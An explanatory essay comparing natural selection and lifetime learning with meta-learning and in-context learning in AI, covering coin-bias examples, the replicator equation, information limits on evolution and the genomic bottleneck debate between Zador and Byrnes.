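# Evolution as an outer learning loop and in-context learning as its counterpart in AI

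## Two nested loops of learning, with a worked example

In both evolution and the training of AI systems, a slow process produces a fast learner. Natural selection changes the traits animals inherit over many generations, while learning changes what a single animal does within its life. Similarly, a long training process sets the internal numbers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The trained model can then pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while those numbers stay the same. Researchers often describe both cases as an outer loop that shapes a learner over many tasks or lifetimes, and an inner loop in which that learner learns on one task or within one life.

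The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) draws the parallel in passing. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer builds a framework on it in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. Others use it to argue about how much data an AI system should need, whether it can keep learning after training ends, and what goals training is likely to produce. The strength of these arguments depends on how well the two cases match.

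### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It passes each input through layers of simple units that multiply and add, producing intermediate values called activations. Unlike weights, which persist from one input to the next, activations change with every input. Training usually means gradient descent. A program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then works out which direction to adjust each weight to lower the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process many times.

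Most current language models are transformers, a network design that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). An operation called attention combines the activations at each token with those at earlier ones. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, gradient descent adjusts the weights to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of right answers. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

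In in-context learning, a model improves at a task by using information in its prompt, the text it is given. The model's activations carry the improvement, and its weights stay fixed. For example, a model shown five sentences labelled according to an invented scheme can often label a sixth correctly. In-weights learning stores knowledge by changing the weights during training.

### The objective of meta-learning

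Ordinary machine learning looks for weights that give a low loss on one task. Meta-learning optimises a learner over a family of tasks, so that it learns new tasks of that family faster. Let θ stand for everything the outer loop can adjust, and p(T) for the task distribution, meaning the family of tasks together with their frequencies. The outer loop then solves this problem:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, T) ], with T drawn from p(T)

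Here L(θ, T) is the loss on task T of the learner that θ specifies, after it has learned from the task's data, and E is the average over tasks. Hospedales and colleagues give the same objective in slightly different notation. They also point out that the two loops are asymmetric, because the inner loop runs under the θ that the outer loop has set and cannot change θ while it runs.

The loss can measure performance either only at the end of learning or throughout it. Grimmer compares this to grading by a final exam or by regular assignments, and argues that regular assignments are the better model for a young animal, since an early mistake can kill it.

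A test for telling meta-learning from ordinary learning comes from the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun. An ordinary learner improves with more data from one task, while a meta-learner improves at each task as it encounters more tasks. The distinction disappears when there is only one task, because the ideal preparation for a single task is its solution, as Baxter (2020) observes in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*.

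Transfer learning is easier to confuse with meta-learning. An engineer trains a network on one task and reuses its weights as the starting point for another. This often works, but the original training didn't measure how well the network would learn later. Hospedales and colleagues distinguish meta-learning by its explicit outer objective, which scores that later learning.

Language-model pretraining doesn't fall clearly on either side of that line. It minimizes the summed error over all next tokens, with no separate term for learning speed. But a document is a little like a task, and a model that adjusts its predictions early to the kind of document it is given accumulates less error over the rest of it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, therefore treat the most advanced models as implicitly meta-trained.

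### What an outer loop can set

The outer loop can adjust the learner's starting state. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for initial weights from which a model can learn to perform well on any task in the family after a few steps of gradient descent. Recent work applies this idea to language models that keep updating their weights during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the outer loop finds starting weights suited to further updates on the text the model is processing. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a similar scheme for updating a model's weights with its own reasoning attempts before it produces a final solution.

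An outer loop can also set the update rule, the formula by which connections change. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (Miconi, 2023), simulated evolution tuned both the starting connection weights of a 70-neuron network and how readily each connection could change in response to reward. Each network's lifetime was 400 trials of one of 14 small memory tasks. At generation 0, the networks learned little within a lifetime. After 1,000 generations, they could learn to judge whether two successive signals were the same, a task absent from their evolution.

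In the remaining option, the outer loop sets the network's weights and the inner loop leaves them unchanged. The network holds what it learns about the current task in its activations. Each training cycle described by Genewein and colleagues clears the network's memory, draws a task at random, generates a sequence of data from it, and takes one gradient step towards better predictions. After training, the weights are frozen, but the network still adapts to each new sequence. In-context learning works this way, as do networks that learn to play slot-machine games through reinforcement learning.

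Such fixed networks are fast but may handle unfamiliar tasks less well. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023), a review, reports a comparison on tasks outside the training distribution. As the tasks became more varied, these networks learned strategies that generalised less well than MAML's. A plausible reason is that MAML still runs gradient descent on the new task, and gradient descent does not depend on the task being familiar.

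"Inner" and "outer" are relative terms, which causes some confusion. Miconi's experiment has three loops (evolution, a lifetime, a single trial), and most meta-learning papers would call the middle one the outer loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "inner loop" for the ordinary training of weights and "outer loop" for choosing the settings that govern this training. Pretraining can therefore be an inner loop in one account and an outer loop in another.

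### A factory of coins

Suppose a factory makes coins, and each coin has its own bias, its chance of landing heads. One coin is a task, and the factory's spread of biases is the task distribution. The inner loop watches some flips of one coin and forecasts the next:

forecast = (heads + a) / (flips + a + b)

The numbers a and b work like heads and tails counted before the first real flip. If the coins' biases follow a Beta distribution (one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters a and b, no other forecast does better on average. The outer loop has to find a and b by looking at many coins.

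The near-fair factory has a = b = 20, so roughly 95% of its coins have a bias between 0.35 and 0.65. The lopsided factory has a = b = 0.5, and about two in five of its coins land on the same side more than 90% of the time. Telling the factories apart requires flipping each coin at least twice, because single flips yield heads half the time in both. The second flip matches the first 51% of the time in the near-fair factory and 75% of the time in the lopsided one. Those frequencies are also the correct forecasts of a second head after one head (21/41, or about 0.51, and 1.5/2, or 0.75). Baxter treats the general problem of how many tasks, and how many examples of each, an outer loop needs before its findings hold for new tasks.

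The table compares the two learners. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square gap between the forecast and the coin's true bias after ten flips, across all of a factory's coins.

| Learner | Forecast after one head | Forecast after ten heads in ten flips | Typical error, near-fair factory | Typical error, lopsided factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 20 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| a = b = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

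The learner with a = b = 0.5 needs only four straight heads to raise its forecast to 0.90, while the other learner would need 160. This speed is useful only in the lopsided factory. Among near-fair coins it doubles the error, because the forecast shifts with every chance run of heads or tails. Both learners do the same arithmetic and differ only in the values of a and b, which are fixed beforehand. Those values are an inductive bias, the general name for anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer some conclusions over others.

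A learner can also perform well without learning much. In the near-fair factory, the matched learner's typical error is 0.08 before any flips and 0.07 after ten, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the outer loop.

If the factory changes and starts making lopsided coins, a learner tuned to near-fair coins has a typical error of 0.28 after ten flips, against 0.11 for a learner with the right settings. More flips of the same coin slowly improve the forecast but do not change the starting values of a and b, so the learner begins every new lopsided coin from 20 and 20 again.

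Some changes are worse than that. Suppose half the coins from a factory land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. Setting a and b to about 0.89 reproduces the spread, but after ten straight heads the forecast for another head is 0.92. The right answer is 0.80, since no coin from that factory favors heads more strongly. No choice of a and b fixes this, because the outer loop searches only among Beta distributions and the true distribution isn't one of them. Baxter makes the general point that learning an inductive bias still requires one, because the outer learner can only pick from the biases available to it. Learning the bias still helps, because this higher-level assumption can be much weaker than the bias it leads to.

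Neural networks trained on coin flips come very close to the ideal forecasts. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with every bias equally likely. They then froze the weights and tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 flips, the transformer trained on that kind had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other's (one bit is the loss from forecasting a single flip at fifty-fifty). The difference is 2.290 bits for two ideal forecasters that use the exact distributions of biases the transformers were trained on.

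Genewein and colleagues instead trained networks on coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them to the factory with two kinds of coin. Adding an optimised prefix before the flips could not make the forecasts optimal, but changing the weights could. Evidence in a prompt tends to narrow the forecast towards one bias, and here it has to allow for both kinds of coin.

A mismatch between training and test can also leave an error that no amount of data removes. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences in which every token stood for a pair of independently changing parts, then tested it with the labels shuffled so that the pairing no longer held. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer was still 2.31 bits per token worse than a forecaster who knew the source, compared with 0.07 bits when the labels were in their usual order. The ideal forecaster for the training family had a gap of 2.30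 bits on the shuffled sequences, so almost all of the transformer's gap came from the mismatch rather than the network. These experiments are small and clean, and Genewein and colleagues caution that limited data and imperfect training may keep large language models from reaching the ideal.

### The early history of "learning to learn"

In *Learning to Learn*, Thomas (2019) traces the idea of learning to learn, under other names such as "transfer of training", to at least the 1890s, and finds the phrase itself in a 1942 commentary by the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. The psychologist Harry Harlow made the idea famous with his experiments in 1949. He showed monkeys two objects, one of which hid a reward, and gave them a few trials to work out which one before showing them a new pair.

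The first choice on each pair could only be a guess, so the second choice shows how much a monkey learned from a single trial. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys were right on 52% of second trials over the first eight problems, and on more than 90% over the last 112 of 344. They behaved as if they had learned a rule to stay with the object after a win and switch after a loss. Later experiments in Medin's review found that monkeys remembered individual solutions almost perfectly for at least a day, after as few as six trials on each, although Harlow had doubted that the monkeys would still remember the old problems. The coin learner starts afresh with every coin and does not remember individual earlier coins.

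For a while psychologists used Harlow's procedure to rank species, and rats scored poorly, with 60% correct on second trials after 1,800 visual problems. Thomas recounts that the ranking lost credibility when critics pointed out that it might be measuring eyesight. Three rats that had to pick the odd one out among scented balls reached 87% correct on second trials within 30 problems.

In machine learning, Hospedales and colleagues date the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). It proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two tasks, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, with evolution-like pressure on the strategies. According to the abstract, the computers of the day were too weak to show this working. Schmidhuber's later history of the field, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn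 (1987-)* (2020), reserves "true metalearning" for systems that can rewrite their own learning code in any computable way. This would exclude the coin learner and much of what other researchers call meta-learning.

Yoshua Bengio and Samy Bengio made a more modest and concrete proposal in their technical report *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They treated the rule for changing a connection between neurons as a formula with adjustable parameters, which gradient descent or a genetic algorithm could tune. According to the abstract, circulated in the newsletter Neuron Digest (1990), many networks learning different tasks had to share one rule so that it would not become too specialised. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, a former student of Schmidhuber's, used gradient descent to train LSTMs, networks with a built-in memory, until they could quickly learn new functions from a class such as quadratic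 functions of two variables. The trained networks ran this learning procedure in their activations.

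## Evolution as an optimiser that produces learners

The claim that evolution is an outer loop combines four premises: natural selection is a form of optimisation, it shapes the mechanisms of learning, the environments of an animal's ancestors serve as the task distribution, and animals learn fast because of that selection. Any of these could be false while the others hold. For instance, selection could have optimised bodies well while fast learning was a side effect of brains that grew large for other reasons.

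### Selection and Bayes' rule

The simplest model of selection, the replicator equation, describes a population of several types that all breed true:

new share of a type = old share × fitness of the type / mean fitness of the population

Fitness here is the average number of offspring per individual of the type. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that this has the form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. A type corresponds to a hypothesis, its share to the probability of that hypothesis, and its fitness to the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

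Suppose that types A, B and C make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and that their members leave 1, 2 and 8 offspring each. Mean fitness is then 2. Now suppose a bag holds three kinds of coin in the same proportions, which land heads 10%, 20% and 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, flips it once and gets heads. The equation for the population and Bayes' rule for the coin give the same answer:

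| Type or coin | Share before | Offspring each | Chance of heads | Share or probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

Either a second generation or a second head would bring C to 78%, because only the ratios matter, and 1:2:8 is the same ratio as 0.1:0.2:0.8.

In this example, selection optimises in the sense that it raises mean fitness, from 2 to 4.1 in one generation. The gain of 2.1 equals the variance in fitness (4.2) divided by the old mean, which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem. As long as each type's fitness stays constant, selection alone can't lower the mean, and it raises the mean faster when fitness varies more across the population.

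### Where the likeness ends

Shalizi treats Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation, with selection in a fluctuating environment but no new variation. But many processes of proportional growth have the same form, as Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, and most of them are not inference.

The equation also cannot introduce new types, because a type with a share of zero stays at zero, however fit it would be. According to *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017), adding mutation makes the equation match a different calculation, the prediction step in a hidden Markov model, where the quantity being estimated may change between observations. For asexual organisms in a stable environment, Iacovacci instead compares each mutation to a small experiment, with the parent as the control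 and the mutant offspring as the treated case. The change in mean fitness is then Fisher's term plus the average effect of new mutations, which is negative when most mutations do harm.

Real populations are finite, so chance also affects which types spread. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation that raises fitness by 5% has only about a one-in-ten chance of spreading through a large population. The replicator equation leaves out this random change in the frequency of types, which biologists call genetic drift.

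A more serious difference is that selection need not have a fixed objective. Harper notes that a type's fitness can depend on the whole population, whereas in Bayes' rule the likelihood of one hypothesis doesn't depend on the probabilities of the others. Let x be the share of cooperators in a population, and suppose that cooperators leave 1 + 2x offspring while cheats leave 2 + 2x. Cheats always leave one more, so they take over. As they do, mean fitness, which is 2 + x, falls from nearly 3 to 2, even though the population follows the replicator equation exactly. Harper proves that near a mix of types that resists invasion, the statistical distance between that mix and the current population shrinks steadily. But the interactions among the types determine that end point, whereas in training a loss function sets it from outside.

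The closest match to the training of neural networks comes from Grimmer, who models an asexual lineage whose genes are continuous numbers. While the population's variance is small, its average genotype moves up the slope of log fitness each generation. This variance sets the step size, and following one randomly chosen branch of the lineage adds noise. The slope can differ from one generation to the next, much as each step of gradient descent usually uses a different batch of data. The result is derived from assumptions, including asexual reproduction and mutations that are equally likely in every direction.

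A genome gets far less informative feedback than a network in training. Gradient descent gives every weight its own correction at each step. An animal may make thousands of mistakes in its life, but they affect the next generation's genes only through whether it survives and how many offspring it leaves.

### How much information selection adds per generation

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much information a genome can gain through such a narrow channel. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how improbable a genome would be by chance. He found that it grows in proportion to the fitness lost in replacing one gene variant with a better one. His figure for that loss, 0.199, corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated a total gain of around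 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each pair has n offspring on average, the information expressed in a species' traits cannot grow in the long run by more than about log₂(n/2) bits per generation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a pair with 16 offspring, of which 2 survive. Selection keeps one in eight, which provides 3 bits of information. The limit covers the whole species and all its traits together, so only part of that information can go to the brain.

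The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 and repeated it in his 2003 textbook. In his model, which Worden quotes in order to criticise, each site in a genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. It gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of the square root of the genome's size with recombination, the shuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain with recombination is around 10,000 bits per generation.

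In a smaller genome of 10,000 sites that start out random, scores average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the top half raises the average by about 40. The offspring inherit that higher average, and recombination restores much of the spread that selection removed, so the next generation can make a similar gain. Worden's limit for the same population, with four offspring per pair, is 1 bit.

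Part of this gap comes from using different units. One round of selection raises each site's chance of being good only from 50% to 50.4%. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. By that measure, the 40 extra good sites amount to about half a bit. But the shifts compound, and at the model's pace nearly all 10,000 sites would be good within a few hundred generations. Specifying them at 1 bit per generation would take 10,000 generations.

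The rest of the dispute is about how genes combine to affect fitness. Worden calls additive fitness absurd, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme in it fails, which makes fitness more like a product than a sum. But a product alone would not restore his limit, because the model uses only the ranking of individuals. If each good site multiplies fitness by the same factor, the individual with more good sites still ranks higher. MacKay's result requires that a change that helps in one genome also helps in most others.

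Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe the opposite extreme, in which every site affects the value of every other. A random genome of 5 million sites then stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change would lower fitness. Counting the sites that selection now protects would credit this genome with 10 million bits, even though selection has changed almost none of those sites.

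Hledík and colleagues prove more generally that the information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size times the variation in fitness, or twice that when selection acts on both parents. Selection uses fitness differences most efficiently when it acts weakly on many sites at once. In their simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites each, weak selection maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per site. They trace the stricter limits of Kimura and Worden to models that leave out chance, which in effect describe strong selection. One bit per generation is not a general limit, and the true figure depends on population size, sex and how genes interact. The total information a genome can hold is a separate constraint.

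### Ancestral environments as a task distribution

In a meta-learning program, an engineer chooses the tasks and how often each one appears. In evolution, a past situation shapes an animal lineage only to the extent that success in it changed the number of offspring, so a rare famine can have more influence than a daily nuisance.

Task sampling also differs. Grimmer imagines a flock of birds that must recognise brown snakes on red dirt in one generation and alligators in murky water in another. All the birds alive at one time face the same predators, so the lineage samples its task distribution about once per generation. In Miconi's simulation, the program drew tasks at random for each generation's 500 networks, so nearly every generation faced all 14 tasks. Selection on a real lineage could easily adapt the animals to the last few environments instead of preparing them for the whole range.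 Animals also change their surroundings, which no fixed task distribution allows for.

Grimmer's birds show how such an environment could reward fast learning. Each failure to recognise a predator carries a small chance ε of death. If fₙ is the chance of failing the nth encounter, then:

log chance of surviving childhood = sum over encounters of log(1 − ε fₙ)

With ε at 2%, a bird that fails 10 encounters has an 82% chance of surviving childhood, and one that fails 40 has a 45% chance, even if both end up equally skilled. Grimmer splits the resulting slope of log fitness into a part that changes the brain's starting state and a part that changes its learning rule.

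For the philosophy of science, he proposes using simulated evolution to decide between nativism, which holds that much of the mind's structure is innate, and empiricism, which credits general-purpose learning. He argues that neural networks trained in the usual way cannot settle the question, because engineers start them from random weights and give them a hand-written learning rule, which assumes a broadly empiricist answer. Evolutionary meta-learning allows both innate structure and general-purpose learning to evolve, and the fitness landscape determines which one spreads. The proposal is still theoretical, and the result would depend on how closely the simulated landscape resembled that of our ancestors.

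### Simulations in which learning evolves

In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers evolved the learning rule itself. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that copies, mixes and mutates strings of digits and keeps the better ones, to search for a formula for changing the connections in small single-layer networks. He scored each formula by how well networks using it learned a set of simple classification tasks. Some runs produced the delta rule, which engineers had devised decades earlier. Formulas tended to work on new tasks if they had evolved on many tasks, but not if they had evolved on very few.

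The Baldwin effect is the influence of learning within a lifetime on the evolution of inherited traits. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Fernando and colleagues evolved starting weights and learning settings for deeper networks. Each network learned from a few examples by gradient descent, and selection then acted on its performance. As in biology, offspring inherited the starting weights but not the learned ones. On simple problems, the gradient-based method MAML needed less data than evolution, but evolution could handle an inner loop of any length.

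Miconi evolved both the starting weights and how readily each connection could change, and ran the most informative controls. Selection used only a network's average error over the last 100 of its 400 trials. The task held out for testing was to judge whether two signals match, which is equivalent to a simplified version of Harlow's monkey experiment. The first signal represents which of two objects the experimenter uncovers, the second represents whether food is under it, and the correct answer represents the object to choose next.

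When Miconi prevented the connections from changing during life, the networks failed even on an easier task, and doubling the number of neurons didn't help. Allowing changes among only 10 neurons restored some of the ability, so extra storage doesn't explain the difference. Miconi also replaced evolution with a single life of 1,000 tasks in a row, but performance on the matching task stayed at chance. In this setup, practice alone did not make up for the lack of an evolved starting point.

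*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 preprint from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, lacks a control of this kind. According to the reviews that the journal eLife published with it, the networks in each generation train briefly by gradient descent before selection, and three of them then seed the next generation, with random changes to their weights. Scores barely improved over 4,000 generations, but the evolved networks mastered the task quickly when they trained for longer.

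The first reviewer asked for a baseline without selection, in which a network trains briefly, receives random noise and trains again. Without this baseline, one can't rule out that the result comes from many short training runs strung together. The second reviewer understood the method as passing on only untrained starting weights. If that is right, training cannot accumulate across generations, and random drift would be the more useful baseline. This reviewer also considered the algorithm a rediscovery, very close to MAML, its evolutionary version ES-MAML, and the work of Fernando and colleagues. Another concern was that the networks evolved on a single task, so they may simply have come to represent each item differently, which would make almost any later sorting easier.

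Frans and Witkowski (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, did include a drift baseline, in a much simpler world. Each genome was two numbers, one that set its fitness and one that set the size of its offspring's mutations. The second number had no effect on its bearer's fitness, but it rose steadily when many lineages survived side by side. It showed no trend when only the best genome survived each generation, or when survival was random. Selection can thus build up a capacity to improve that brings no immediate benefit. However, the improvement happens across generations, not within a life. Fitness in this world also has no ceiling, so larger mutations never overshoot a peak.

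### From simulated learners to animals

Together these experiments show that selection on performance can produce better learners, including learners that cope with tasks their ancestors never met. They are weaker evidence that such selection is why animals learn fast, because the experimenters supplied much of what would have had to arise naturally. Miconi designed the basic learning rule by hand, gave all the tasks the same format and imposed no fitness penalty for learning. In place of reproduction, a program averaged each generation's mutations, weighted by how well the networks carrying them had done, and passed the result to a standard optimiser.

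The score in these simulations of lifetime learning also measured performance directly, either during or after learning. Natural selection favours learning only insofar as it leads to more offspring. An animal can leave more offspring by learning to avoid a predator, but also by growing a thicker shell or hatching with a fear of that predator. Selection can have made a species a fast learner only if its ancestors differed in learning ability, passed those differences on, and left more offspring because of them. Breeding experiments and comparisons between related species can test whether these conditions hold, whereas in a simulation they are built in from the start.

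Experience within a life can also speed up learning. Harlow's monkeys needed hundreds of problems before they could reliably solve a new one after a single trial. Their genes may explain why they could benefit from so much practice, but their final speed also came from the practice. Miconi's networks had only one task per life, so his simulation cannot separate these two sources of speed.

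## What the genome can carry and the genomic bottleneck argument

A genome can hold only a limited amount of information, however quickly selection adds to it, and the human genome is far too small to list every connection in a human brain. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador named this mismatch the genomic bottleneck in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019). He concluded that the genome holds compressed rules for wiring the brain, and that these rules give animals much of their behaviour at birth. Others conclude instead from the same mismatch that the genome holds mainly learning rules and drives, and that each animal has to learn most of what it knows.

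### The arithmetic

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. These come in four kinds, so each can carry at most 2 bits:

genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them. To record where one connection leads, a list has to pick out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits:

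wiring: 10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list is about 600,000 times too long for the genome, which Zador rounds up to six orders of magnitude. His estimate leaves out connection strengths, which would add a few bits per connection. It also includes the order in which each neuron's targets are listed, which is irrelevant and takes up 8 or 9 bits per connection. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of 600,000.

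In a small enough animal, the genome has room for a full list of the connections between neurons, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) show in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Picking one neuron out of 302 takes just over 8 bits, so the full list would take about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold around 200 million bits, over 3,000 times as much. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, which is consistent with the idea that their genes specify each connection. But spare capacity doesn't prove that the genome stores anything like a list.

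Even a genome as large as the marbled lungfish's, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as ours, would fall short of what humans need by a factor of about 15,000. Zador takes the lungfish as a hint that our genome could have grown, and that its small size may therefore be an advantage. This is weak evidence, because extra DNA does not necessarily carry extra information. Mutations gradually scramble any sequence that selection does not maintain, and each additional useful sequence adds to the harmful mutations that selection must remove. The practical limit may therefore be the amount of information selection can maintain, which may be far less than the genome has room for.

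### Zador's argument for innate wiring

Zador's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Many animals do complicated things too soon after birth to have learned them. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours.
2. Behaviour depends on how neurons connect. If experience did not set up the connections behind these abilities, the genome must have.
3. In a large brain, the genome cannot specify connections one by one.
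4. It must therefore encode rules that generate them as the brain develops, for instance by repeating the same small circuit many times.

Zador accepts that learning matters and describes inherited wiring as a scaffold for it. For example, young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using neurons that become active when the rat is in particular places. Rats inherit the tendency to form such maps but learn the content of each one.

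He also suggests that a tight bottleneck improves the rules. A small genome has no room for wiring that suits only one narrow situation, so selection may favour simple rules that work across many. This does not follow from the four steps above, because a small genome could also hold a few rules that each suit one narrow situation. Experiments are needed to test whether compression helps with new tasks.

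### The argument for inherited learning rules

The opposing argument also starts from the amount of information in a brain's connections. If it far exceeds what the genome can supply, the rest has to come from elsewhere, and experience is the obvious source. The animal then mostly inherits a way of learning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* that animals acquire more information during life than they inherit, and that a small genome leaves room for learning while leaving little for evolution to do.

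Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, reaches a similar view, mostly through different arguments. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up over 90% of the human brain by volume, at first produce outputs that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning. The genome still supplies their learning rules, large-scale layout and settings such as learning rates, so they are not blank slates. Byrnes contrasts these regions with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where evolved circuits work from birth.

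*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that endorses this division, suggests another job for the genome. Evolution may have built many specific cost functions, internal measures of error that train different parts of the cortex in what the animal needs to learn.

Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence:

- **Newborns.** Some researchers find that regions below the cortex control most of what newborns do. By one account, cortical control of the eyes, face and limbs is absent at birth and emerges over the first year and beyond.
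- **Uniformity.** Byrnes believes that all parts of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm, although adults use different parts for vision, language and planning. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this. He acknowledges that opinions on uniformity differ.
- **Random wiring.** The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte dictates the inputs to each one, and infers that the fine wiring is random. Other neurons could then make sense of the mixtures only by learning. In a similar structure in fruit flies, genetically identical animals do have different connections.

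He gives most weight to how well the hypothesis has helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is harder for an outsider to check. He uses the size of the genome only in the argument about granule cells, so his account would still stand even if the gap turned out to be much smaller.

Byrnes criticises Zador for discussing the brain as a whole without asking whether the cortex and brainstem learn differently. Their positions are closer than they look once the two regions are considered separately. Byrnes accepts that evolved innate behaviours can play a large role, provided that circuits outside the learning regions produce them. They disagree about whether the cortex contains useful knowledge before it has learned anything.

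Dividing the brain this way still leaves a bottleneck, because listing even 1% of the brain's connections would take about 6,000 times the capacity of the genome. The innate circuits that Byrnes describes would probably need compressed wiring rules too.

### Does a small genome mean little knowledge?

The genome cannot list the brain's wiring, but it could still hold knowledge, because the rule that produces a network can be much shorter than a list of its connections. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. Zador gives a more interesting example: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. That instruction is short and specifies a very capable network, but carrying it out takes an enormous search. In an animal, much of that search would be learning, so the example supports Byrnes's view at least as well as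 Zador's.

Even so, a genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ wiring diagrams, a tiny fraction of those the full list could describe. It cannot store 10¹⁵ bits of unrelated facts, but it can hold a great deal of knowledge. A long novel takes up about a megabyte as plain text, so 0.75 gigabytes is enough for about 750 of them. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, and much of our DNA has no known function, but even 1% of it would hold 60 million bits.

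Getting knowledge from the genome into the brain may be harder than storing it. Genes affect behaviour through the growth of cells, and they can target an eye or a spinal cord because those develop in predictable places. But Byrnes points out that the neurons that represent a learned concept vary with what the individual learns, so genes cannot target them in advance. This favours innate knowledge that links a simple sensory pattern to a response.

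Mice show knowledge of this kind when they respond defensively to a dark shape expanding overhead, which resembles a diving bird. Zador counts the response as innate, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that the genome supplies only general learning rules. It is less of a problem for Byrnes, who cites a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects approaching birds and connects directly to one that makes the mouse run. The response could therefore be innate even if all the knowledge in the cortex is learned.

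Burrowing is a harder case. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice dig simpler ones without it. When deer mice raise oldfield pups from birth, the pups still dig long burrows with an emergency exit. They can't have copied this from their foster parents, so information about the burrow's shape must have come through the genome.

That information could be a ready-made digging routine, or it could be a sense of how a burrow should feel, with the mouse learning by practice how to make one. Byrnes imagines a similar case in which a bird innately recognises a good song but has to learn to sing one by trial and error. Fostering cannot distinguish an inherited routine from an inherited sense, because it changes the pup's parents but still lets the pup practise.

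A stricter experiment also rules out practice. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, by Lachi, Huang and colleagues, describes fish in which researchers blocked all neural activity during development, so the fish could not learn even before hatching. As soon as the activity returned, they could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw. Swimming is simpler than building a burrow, but the experiment shows that development alone can produce working links between sight and movement.

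### A small network that generates a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested how much of a neural network's skill remains after compression. A small "genomic" network generates the weights of a much larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing neurons connect to the right cells. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces the large network, which the researchers then test before training it directly.

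| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
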